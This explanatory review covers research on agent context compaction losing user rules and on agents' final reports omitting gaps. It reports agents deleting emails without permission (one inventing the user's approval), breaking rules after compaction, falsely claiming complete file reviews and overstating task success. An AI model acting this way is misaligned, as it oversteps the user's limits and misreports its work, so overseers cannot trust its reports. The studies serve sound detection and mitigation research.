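*Lost in Context Compaction* describes an experiment based on a case like Yue's. An agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b received an inbox of 460 emails and a request to suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The inbox came to about 157,000 tokens, and compaction, which used OpenClaw's summary prompt, started at 100,000. A script then prompted the agent with phrases such as "Keep going" but never gave it permission to delete anything.

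The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of them. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). Where the instruction had survived, the agent deleted emails in 2 of 25 sessions (8%). In one session, the summary also redescribed the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten.

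The researchers produced only 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, so the sample is smaller than it looks. Comparing the sessions before and after compaction also doesn't separate the effect of the summary from that of the agent's progress through the inbox. A second test avoids this problem by restarting the agent from the same 20 summaries and repeating the instruction in the next message. Repeating the instruction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

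In 13 sessions, however, the agent deleted emails even though it had just received the instruction. In one, it wrote something resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the deletion tool. Losing the instruction was therefore a major cause of the deletions but not the only one. The experiment makes Yue's explanation more plausible, though it can't show what her own agent's summary contained.

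### How often a constraint survives

For a broader test, the researchers wrote 15 constraints, such as an instruction never to include the user's name in a reply. They planted each one in the first user message of 150 session histories, 50 each from chat, tool use and online research. An LLM judge checked whether the summary of each history still stated the constraint. The judge's verdicts matched a human reader's on all 50 summaries in a sample.

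On average, 17% of the constraints survived. That figure includes two methods that don't write a summary at all, one of which keeps only the last five turns while the other deletes individual words. Both lost almost every constraint. The average for the summaries alone is about 23%, but results varied widely with the model, the prompt and the kind of session:

| Model and summary prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
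|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The histories were about 100,000 tokens long for gpt-oss-120b and 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini. OpenClaw's prompt, which has a section for constraints, did better on tool use and research but worse on chat.

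The chat results may not reflect real chats well, because the researchers joined an average of 128 separate conversations to reach 100,000 tokens. A summariser might reasonably treat a request from the first conversation as finished, even though it began with "For the rest of this session". But the 100,000-token research histories were continuous sessions, and gpt-oss-120b still lost at least 80% of the constraints in them. The researchers also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests. None of the six methods tested on these kept more than 28.6%.

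Summaries lost more constraints when the history was longer. In tool-use sessions, the best open model kept about 90% of constraints from a 10,000-token history, but 36% from a 100,000-token one. The summaries hardly grew (from 533 to 631 tokens with OpenClaw's prompt), so each had to cover far more material in almost the same space.

The position of a constraint affected its survival too much for concision pressure to be the main explanation for these omissions. In the 100,000-token tool-use sessions, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the latest. A constraint takes up the same few words in the summary wherever it comes from. Halving the history raised survival from 36% to 59% for constraints at the start, but only from 80% to 81% for those at the end. The researchers attribute this to distance from the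 summary request, which comes after the whole history. The model seems to omit early instructions more because it overlooks them than because it runs out of space.

The losses also changed what the model did. In a test with six constraints and working tools, the model complied in 31.8% of clear cases when it worked from a summary, only slightly more than the 27.8% when it had never received the constraint. Adding the constraint after the summary raised compliance to 99.7%. Keeping the full history instead of summarising it gave 73.4% compliance, so it isn't a complete solution.

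### Removing a rule and putting it back

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested more directly whether losing a rule causes a model to break it. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The model then did routine work before receiving a request that conflicted with the rule, such as sending a draft contract to an external lawyer. A program checked whether the model's action had the forbidden effect, so the main result doesn't depend on an LLM judge.

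Chen ran nine such tasks three times on each of seven models. With the full history available, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 4% and GLM-5.1 never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each did so in 59%. Models that had never received the rule went against it in 47% of sessions.

Chen then edited the summaries given to GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it. Restoring the rule, with no other change to the summary, reduced this to zero, which is strong evidence that the omission caused the violations.

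Chen also had three models continue from each other's summaries, with 15 sessions for each pairing. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke the rule in more than half of the sessions when it worked from another model's summaries. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent. The summariser's effect is well supported, but the agent matters too, since Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek did when both used DeepSeek's summaries.

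Compaction raised violations of ordinary company rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English, by 50 percentage points, compared with only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models have usually been trained to refuse unsafe requests, so they may still refuse if the summary has lost the rule. But a model can't apply a company's $100 limit unless the limit is in its context.

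### From 300 words to 15

In one experiment, Chen varied only the word limit on the summary. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Violations rose from 7% to 28% across the models, and from 20% to 65% for DeepSeek.

The tighter limit itself caused rules to be dropped from the summaries, and the agents then broke those rules more often. Violations rose less than omissions because an agent sometimes avoids a forbidden action even when the rule is missing from its summary.

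Some loss is almost unavoidable in the shortest summaries. "Never send email to a recipient outside the company domain" is ten words long, which leaves five for everything else in a 15-word summary. At 300 words the same rule would take up about 3% of the space, but 12% of summaries lost it. Those losses look like poor selection, which a larger word budget might not fix.

The sweep tracked only the rule, so it doesn't show whether rules disappeared faster than other content. Wang and colleagues' handoff experiment is better evidence, because the facts survived a tighter cap but the phrases limiting their use did not.

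Few developers would ask for a 15-word summary of a long session. Chen set a tight limit in the main experiment so that the rule would compete for space, and the 30% violation rate there is close to the result for 15 words. With a more ordinary limit, the rate might be nearer 7%. But Chen's histories were also short. The uncompressed version in one test was 5,900 tokens, so a 300-word summary would be roughly a fifteenth of its length. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, the average 100,000-token history was 182 times as long as what replaced it. A 300-word limit that may be generous for Chen's sessions could therefore be severe for a day's work by a coding agent.

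Chen also tested several existing agent frameworks, with 20 sessions for each combination. With the official summariser from LangMem, a popular memory library, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of sessions and GLM in 70%. The problem therefore also occurs outside summaries written for the experiment, though the requests were still designed to test the rule.

### Task scores that don't show the loss

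In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested how compaction affects agents' performance on jobs lasting several hours, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. They triggered compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and two at the highest.

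The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which have context windows of about a million tokens, barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse on the paper task at low thresholds, scoring 0.38 at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above.

The researchers say the scores held steady because most of what the agent needs is still on disk. If a summary omits how a function works, the agent can open the file. The task's rules, however, were only in the first message. The program-rebuilding task had three: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth, although the prompt called for constraints that should persist.

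Some of that rise reflects which models remained in the sample. GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 lost 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. At the lowest threshold, Codex also compacted about 28 times per run across the three benchmarks and Claude about five, so the later summaries come mostly from the models that lose more rules. Repeated summarising probably contributes to the rise as well. In one of Chen's tests, violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

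Salle and colleagues then turned to 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. What it lost depended heavily on the kind of instruction:

- Specifications of what to build disappeared 6.2% of the time.
- Instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, disappeared 35.9% of the time.
- Limits on what to change, such as "don't touch X", disappeared 36.8% of the time.

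A second LLM judge found a higher overall loss, 24.5% instead of 19%, but again found that specifications survived best.

The 81% is far above the 17% in *Lost in Context Compaction*, but the two figures measure different things. Many of the constraints in the real sessions described the product, which a summary would naturally mention. The judge for the real sessions also counted a constraint as kept if the summary clearly implied it, while the other judge required a stated instruction. The models differed too. The real sessions are probably the better guide for a user of a current coding agent, but 44 sessions from one product is a small sample.

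A lost rule often has no consequences. Half of the constraints that the summaries dropped never became relevant again. Among those that did, the agent violated 7 of 24 (29%), compared with 26 of 137 (19%) among those the summaries kept. That difference could easily be due to chance. In Chen's experiment, by contrast, the next request always went against the rule. The 30% from that experiment is an estimate of the risk when a rule matters soon after an aggressive compaction, and is weak evidence of how many ordinary sessions go wrong.

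### Keeping rules outside the summary

An obvious remedy is to ask the model more firmly to keep constraints. *Lost in Context Compaction* tested this on the chat histories by adding a line to Anthropic's prompt that asked the model to preserve every lasting instruction from the user. The survival rate rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another open model, Qwen3-30B.

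Storing the constraints separately worked much better. The researchers had a small model read each user message as it arrived and decide whether it contained an instruction meant to last. If so, the model added a one-sentence version to a list, which went into the context after the summary. This kept 90.3% of constraints in chat, 93.7% in tool use and 95.1% in research. The result fits the explanation based on distance, since the small model never had to find an instruction in 100,000 tokens of other text.

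However, the test probably overstates how well the extractor works. The planted constraints began with "For the rest of this session", and the extractor was looking for instructions that should outlast the current request. A real user may just write "don't touch the login page". The extractor also reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent opened. The researchers describe how it adds constraints to the list but not how it removes one that the user has withdrawn.

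Once a rule has been identified, keeping it takes few tokens. Chen stored each rule outside the summary and put it back word for word after every compaction, a method known as pinning. This used about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero for all seven models. Pinning didn't make the models too cautious either. They completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary history. But pinning needs a rule that someone can quote, and a user who has corrected an agent three times without stating a general rule hasn't provided one.

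Anthropic advises Claude Code users to put any rule that must survive compaction in the project's main instruction file. Rules that load only when the agent works on certain files become part of the message history and are lost when compaction summarises it. For Anthropic's general service, *Compaction overview* suggests keeping recent turns word for word. It also suggests writing a new summary prompt if the default one drops something needed later, but this helps only developers who have noticed the loss.

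A model may disregard even a pinned rule, as the 13 inbox sessions with a repeated instruction showed. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that the model treats instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action whatever the model decides, a user has to change a permission setting or add a hook, a small program that runs before the action. If an email agent's deletion tool required a click from the user, the agent couldn't empty the inbox on its own, even if a summary had omitted the user's instruction.

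### Is a lost instruction a lost caveat?

The instruction "Don't delete anything until I confirm" limits a task much as the kidney disease warning limits a recommendation. Summaries of the real coding sessions fit this comparison well: they mostly kept the description of the product and more often lost the limits on how to make it.

Someone reading a summary of a medical paper can check the paper for missing caveats. After compaction, an agent relies on a summary of its own history. If that summary omits a rule, the agent has no reason to search the stored history for it. The user knows the rule but may never look at the summary.

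Standing instructions are also easier to protect than factual caveats. A user who gives a standing instruction knows at the time that it should last, which is why extraction and pinning can work. A factual caveat often becomes important only later. Suppose an agent researching the blood pressure tablet reads the warning about kidney disease, compacts its history, and then receives a request to draft advice for patients. An extractor that reads only user messages would have missed the warning, because it came from a web page.

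None of the three studies of compaction counted caveats of that kind. The limiting phrases in Wang and colleagues' handoff test included hedges as well as restrictions, so compaction probably puts factual caveats at risk too. But the rates measured for instructions may not apply to them.

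## What agents leave out of their reports

An agent writes summaries for itself during compaction, and when the job is over it writes one for the user that covers what it did, what it found and what is left to do.

Such a report can shorten its source far more than most summaries do. In one of the review tasks below, an agent received about 381,000 tokens of files and had to write a one-page brief. If the page holds 500 words, or roughly 650 tokens, that is an almost 600-fold reduction. Most of the loss is harmless, since users rarely want to hear about every file an agent opened. But the agent is also describing its own work, and a sentence like "I didn't read 46 of the files" takes space from the findings and makes the work look worse. The user may have nothing to check the report against, because people delegate tasks so that they don't have to watch them.

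### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how often agents disclose such gaps. It gave 12 models five review tasks: auditing a billing service's security, checking the configuration of a company's servers, deciding whether a payments service was ready for release, vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's work from 519 documents. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. Every task called for a one-page brief, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

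A program then searched the log of each run for text from every file. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. For those 774 incomplete runs, an LLM judge compared the brief with the list of unread files. The agent falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of them, did not disclose the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, and their combined share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

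The researchers built these tasks to demand thorough reading, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, not to everything agents do.

### False claims and undisclosed gaps

A false claim of a complete review is an error of commission, and a reader can refute it by checking the log. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full.

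A silent omission is a gap in the work that an agent doesn't disclose. In its release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" and listed the parts it had inspected. Every number was correct, but the agent had never opened 85 of the modules, and compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model. The agent didn't mention in its brief that it hadn't read those files.

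The table covers the eight proprietary models. The percentages are shares of each model's incomplete runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | False claim of a complete review | Gap undisclosed | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
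| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |

Grok-4.6 admitted the gap in only a quarter of its incomplete runs, though it would look like the most honest of these models in a test that counted only false statements. The split between the two misleading columns is less certain than their total, because when the researchers had the judge repeat its verdicts, most of the disagreements were about whether a brief had claimed full coverage or only failed to mention the gap.

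To see whether the unread files mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that read something from every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Those that didn't disclose that they had left files unread missed 42.0%, and those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%.

Agents that admitted a gap had the highest miss rate, 76.8%, partly because more of these runs came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot. The mix of tasks may also affect the other comparisons. The admissions were still useful. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 said how many proofs it had read line by line and called the 113 unread ones in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you". It missed one of the three defects, but its reader knew that the review was unfinished.

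### Reports from real coding sessions

These tasks were artificial, although the agents ran in the same software that customers use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The researchers first looked for cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They then sorted 339 claims from 258 such cases into four categories, with some claims belonging to more than one.

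| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported that all changes were in place, but part of the page still had the old text boxes |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented a possible cause of silent audio as the established one |
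| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent credited a new fix with a health check of an older version |

Many of these claims were based on real work, but the report left out a caveat. In one case, an agent rebuilt a plugin for OpenCode, a coding program, and tested whether it would start. The test used a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should "start normally". The user tried it straight away, and it hung. Yang and colleagues suggest a report that keeps the test result and adds "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." That caveat is seven words long, so it would have fit even within the 100-word limit that Anthropic once put on Claude Code's final responses.

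In the audio example, the agent dropped a hedge. An assessment it had delegated suggested that a component might not be receiving sound. In the final report, the agent stated that the component carried no audio data, although nothing in the session had isolated it as the cause.

Because the 339 claims come from disputes that users started, they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. To estimate this, Yang and colleagues took one report from each of several hundred randomly chosen sessions. Of the 435 work reports, 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the rate inside companies may differ. The count also covers only claims that agents made, so omitting a failed test from a report would not add to it.

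Rewards for precision also fail to penalize omissions. In another session, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places but had added it in only six. A good correction would keep the six and flag the seventh, but deleting the whole statement would also remove the error. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend testing graders on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one faithful and one that hedges too much.

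Users can't be relied on to catch what is missing. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users read descriptions of agent failures and rated the ones they considered more severe as harder to notice. The study also collected 6,623 failures described on Reddit, of which 10.3% concerned agents that misreported their own actions. That share covers only failures that people noticed and chose to post about.

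### Five limitations, but not the two that mattered

An agent writing a longer report has more room for caveats, but it may include the wrong ones. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 research tasks drawn mostly from recent papers. Each run went from an initial idea to a written report, taking about 92 steps on average.

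In one case, GLM-5.2 studied what stops small businesses from adopting new technology. It built a model that gave each barrier a weight, and reported that removing the skills barrier would help most, raising adoption by 3.71 percentage points. Its report listed five limitations but, according to Fei and colleagues, left out the two that invalidate the result.

One omitted caveat was that the agent had chosen the weights itself. If someone gives skills the largest weight, the model will rank skills first, whatever is true of real businesses. The agent had described the weights as "literature-justified assumptions", but the limitations didn't explain that the ranking followed from them. The agent also reported a robustness check that varied the same weights by up to 40%. Such a check shows how sensitive the ranking is to the weights but can't show that they were right, though a reader could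 easily take it as reassurance that they were.

The other missing limitation was that the study answered a different question, since the benchmark called for a measure of prediction error and the agent never computed one. This is a less convincing example of an omission, because the agent isn't given the original paper's results and may not have known which measure was expected. But the first omission is enough to show that a report can look candid by listing five true limitations and still leave the reader believing a ranking that its author had built in.

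An automated judge with access to all the files found that agents omitted critical limitations in 62.2% of the 800 runs. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a sample of 50 runs (0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement), but Fei and colleagues don't report the agreement for omitted limitations alone, so the rate is only a rough estimate.

### What a length limit does to a report

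The length of a report affects how much of its subject an agent covers. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models that research a topic in a fixed copy of Wikipedia and write a report. Each report gets a coverage score that combines how broadly and how deeply it covers the relationships between topics on a hidden checklist. On 24 of the tasks, the researchers ran every model again with a target of 1,200 words.

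| Model | Words, before → after | Coverage, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 2,252 → 1,198 | 49.1% → 43.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 1,899 → 1,350 | 45.1% → 41.9% |
| GLM 5.2 | 1,622 → 1,496 | 45.2% → 44.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1,448 → 1,225 | 43.2% → 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,308 → 1,239 | 36.9% → 38.1% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 878 → 1,163 | 35.8% → 33.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 643 → 1,035 | 32.1% → 34.0% |

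Qwen3.8 Max shortened its reports by almost half and lost about an eighth of its coverage, which suggests it cut the least useful material first. But DeepSeek V4 Flash lost nearly as many points after a cut of only 15%, and Qwen3.7 Plus's reports got longer and covered less. The models also redid their research, so some of each change may be due to what they happened to find the second time.

What a report includes matters at least as much as its length. In the main test, which set no common length target, Grok 4.5 averaged 1,732 words and scored 51.0%, while Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research used 8,987 words and scored 46.1%.

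The length test shows that a limit can remove content, but a coverage score doesn't measure whether a report discloses what it left out. Two reports with the same score would differ greatly in value if only one listed the directions left unexplored. Huang and colleagues didn't measure disclosure as they varied length, and Smyth and colleagues, who did measure it, always asked for one page. To test whether length affects disclosure, researchers could take finished runs with known gaps, have the same agent write reports of 50, 200 and 1,000 words from each log, and count how many at each length mention the gap.

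Until someone has such results, the best evidence on brevity is the wording of the reports. In one release check, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 files and claimed in about 13 words to have read them all, "not a sample". In another, it opened 167 and took about 50 words to explain which groups of files it had read in full and what it had searched for in the rest. A tight limit could discourage an explanation that long, but "I read 175 of 221 files" is no longer than the false claim. Both briefs had the same one-page limit, so the limit alone can't explain why only one was honest.

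### Lost memory, unnoticed gaps and rewards for looking finished

An agent might misreport its work because it no longer has the record. Compaction can delete a user's rule, and it could also delete the fact that a review had stopped halfway. This explanation fits the overclaiming results poorly, at least for the proprietary models. The files for four of the five tasks would have filled no more than 27% of the smallest context window, and those for the proof review would have filled 76%. Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to have read 240 proofs when it had read only 0.3% of their text, which is especially hard to explain by lost context.

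Memory may matter more when an agent delegates. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which do part of the job and report back. Requiring them improved coverage and cut false claims of a complete review from 207 to 98 per 600 runs. But undisclosed gaps rose from 69 to 85, even though far fewer reviews were incomplete. Perhaps the main agent saw only its subagents' summaries and had no record of what they had skipped, though the researchers did not test this.

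Poor record-keeping also seems to cause errors in papers written by research agents. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked 256 numbers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. That looks more like a mix-up than invention, although an agent that deliberately picked a more flattering number would produce the same kind of error.

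Some agents may leave a problem out of their reports because they didn't notice it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof to check, in the runs where the model approved the proof, it had restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the difference.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material falsely claimed to have read everything about as often as agents that had read almost all of it. Accidentally overlooking a few files would not explain this pattern, because the false claims would then come mostly from nearly complete reviews.

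In 82.5% of the AutoResearch runs, the judge found that the agent had identified a severe flaw during its own review and delivered the work without fixing it. One agent compared a simple method for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load with a neural network that had barely learned anything. The agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in its review section, but the abstract still opened with the simple method's 22.4% advantage.

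That leaves the possibility that training rewards reports for looking successful. A report may score lower for disclosing a gap than for omitting one the grader can't see. The high share of overstated success in the coding sessions is only weak evidence for this, because users are more likely to challenge a false "done" than an overly modest report. A study by Owen, described by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, provides better evidence. Agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and disclosed the selection only in passing or not at all. Their logs showed that they were aware of the selection, which was out of scope, and removing it eliminated most of the claimed improvement.

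Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI also blamed rewards for a related fault, false claims by its o3 model about its own actions. The company said its graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for reporting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete runs. Training a model to report that a task is impossible may not teach it to report that it stopped early on a task it could have finished.

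Rewards could have this effect even if graders never preferred a false report. If the training tasks were so short that the model always did the work it reported, the reward would not have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only later, on a job tedious enough to cut short. Developers would then need to add longer training tasks, whereas if graders are being fooled, they need to see the log as well as the report. None of these studies changed the reward, so they can't show which explanation is right.

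## How omissions can be detected

Smyth and colleagues could prove that agents had skipped files because they had a list of the required files and a log of what each agent had opened. A summary rarely comes with a list of what it should contain. An omission leaves no sentence to check against the source, so a reviewer has to work out what the summary should contain, decide which of those points matter, and confirm that they are missing.

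### Finding a deleted line

Detecting omissions is simplest when the reviewer has a complete copy and doesn't need to judge importance. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed changes to software. The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for five of the models.

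| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

A short conventional program could get a perfect score by comparing the two versions line by line. The models were much better at finding additions than deletions. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting any, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes.

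Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier tokens as it produces the next one. An inserted line gives the model tokens to attend to, but a deleted line leaves none in the edited copy. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show the number and location of the gaps, which would help any reader.

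*Croissant Tasks* (2026) reports a rerun in which a newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, did far better on two of the three kinds of document, scoring 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers. So attention doesn't make the task impossible. On code changes, the model scored 23.4 with one version of the evaluation program and 44.7 with another, so that result depends heavily on the set-up. Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025, and the benchmark's website, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, ranks only the original 14 models, so it doesn't show how current models perform.

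Even a perfect score would not show that a model can check a summary. A summary leaves out most of its source on purpose and rewords the rest, so a line-by-line comparison would flag almost everything.

### Judges that overlook what a note leaves out

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues tested whether LLM judges can find omissions in clinical notes, where audits show that omissions are common. For the test, they needed notes that were missing only one known fact. They could not use clinicians' own notes because every one they checked had errors or gaps.

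The researchers had a model list the facts in each consultation from the transcript alone, then used three more model calls to check the list. In 27 consultations for which the human writers had already made lists, the model recovered 646 of 650 facts. The researchers used the checked lists to repair the clinicians' notes, then made a copy of each repaired note that differed only in missing one fact.

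Removing a fact completely was hard because 32% of the facts in the notes appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed a check by other models. In some of the failures, the fact remained in different wording. The researchers also kept pairs in which the fact was only partly removed, and labelled them by what remained.

The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, 298 with an omission and 202 with an added or altered statement. The researchers excluded five of the omissions from the main test because they came from consultations used to develop prompts. Of the remaining 293 omissions, 150 left no trace of the fact in the note, 86 left a fragment and 57 left a full restatement elsewhere in the note.

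The researchers then built eight simple judges by combining three choices. A judge could check faithfulness alone or completeness as well, answer yes or no or give a score out of ten, and judge once or combine eight attempts. Their main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the note with the omission below the complete one, with ties counting as half. One judge rated the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%, so its result was 0.27 + 0.315 = 0.585, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

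The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered statements, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The two kinds of pair came from different stages of the project, which could have affected the comparison, but the gap widened slightly when the researchers used only the newly built omissions.

The same weakness appears outside medicine. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) planted errors in answer keys and found that models noticed wrongly added answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. The models caught 30% of the additions and 9% of the omissions after the rate at which they objected to correct keys was subtracted, and the 9% could be due to chance.

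### Remedies that failed

Paired discrimination, which measures how well a judge distinguishes a complete note from a version with an omission, overstates how useful the judge would be in practice, because a hospital checking a new note has no complete version to compare it with. The hospital needs a judge that flags notes with omissions much more often than complete ones. Fox and colleagues consider a judge usable only if it does this while flagging at most 10% of complete notes.

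Asking judges about completeness didn't reliably distinguish notes with omissions from complete ones. The yes-or-no judges with that instruction flagged 40–42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete ones. The best judge that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, a difference small enough to be noise. Combining eight attempts improved paired discrimination by only 0.036 on average.

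Changing the wording of the judge's prompt helped a little. The researchers work for a company that sells evaluation tools, and the prompt for its own faithfulness judge included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, while adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. The gain was real, because all three versions wrongly flagged the same share of complete notes, but that share was 12.1%, above the 10% limit.

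The researchers also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. The most promising rewrite gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the notes used to select it but lost 2.3 points on new notes.

These failures may not hold for other judges, because the judges came from one model family, had their reasoning turned off and could write at most 1,024 tokens. A judge from the Gemini family, using one of the same simple prompts, flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of complete ones. It was still much better at finding additions. Its reasoning could not be turned off, so either the model or the reasoning may explain the improvement.

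### Listing the facts first

What worked better was replacing "is anything missing?" with a series of questions about particular facts. Fox and colleagues did this in two ways.

In the pipeline, one model call lists about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another removes weak items and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. Further calls check whether each fact is in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

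The single prompt gives the judge the same instructions in one call: list the facts, check each one, then score the note out of ten. GEPA had written this prompt in an early search, but it looked like another failure because the judge couldn't carry out the instructions within 1,024 tokens. Concision pressure on the checker had hidden a useful way to find omissions. With reasoning turned on and 12,000 tokens available, the judge gave most complete notes a ten, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower. The figures below use a majority vote over three runs.

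| Judge | Paired discrimination, additions and alterations | Paired discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only, yes or no, one attempt | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, score, eight attempts | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

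Both methods did better on the omissions that mattered most. The pipeline flagged 39.7% of notes missing a critical fact, and the single prompt 58.9%. The pipeline costs $0.45 a note, compared with about $0.05 for the single prompt, but it identifies the missing fact, while the single prompt returns only a number. The pipeline is also poor at catching additions, because an invented statement doesn't remove any listed fact. A hospital using it would also need a faithfulness judge.

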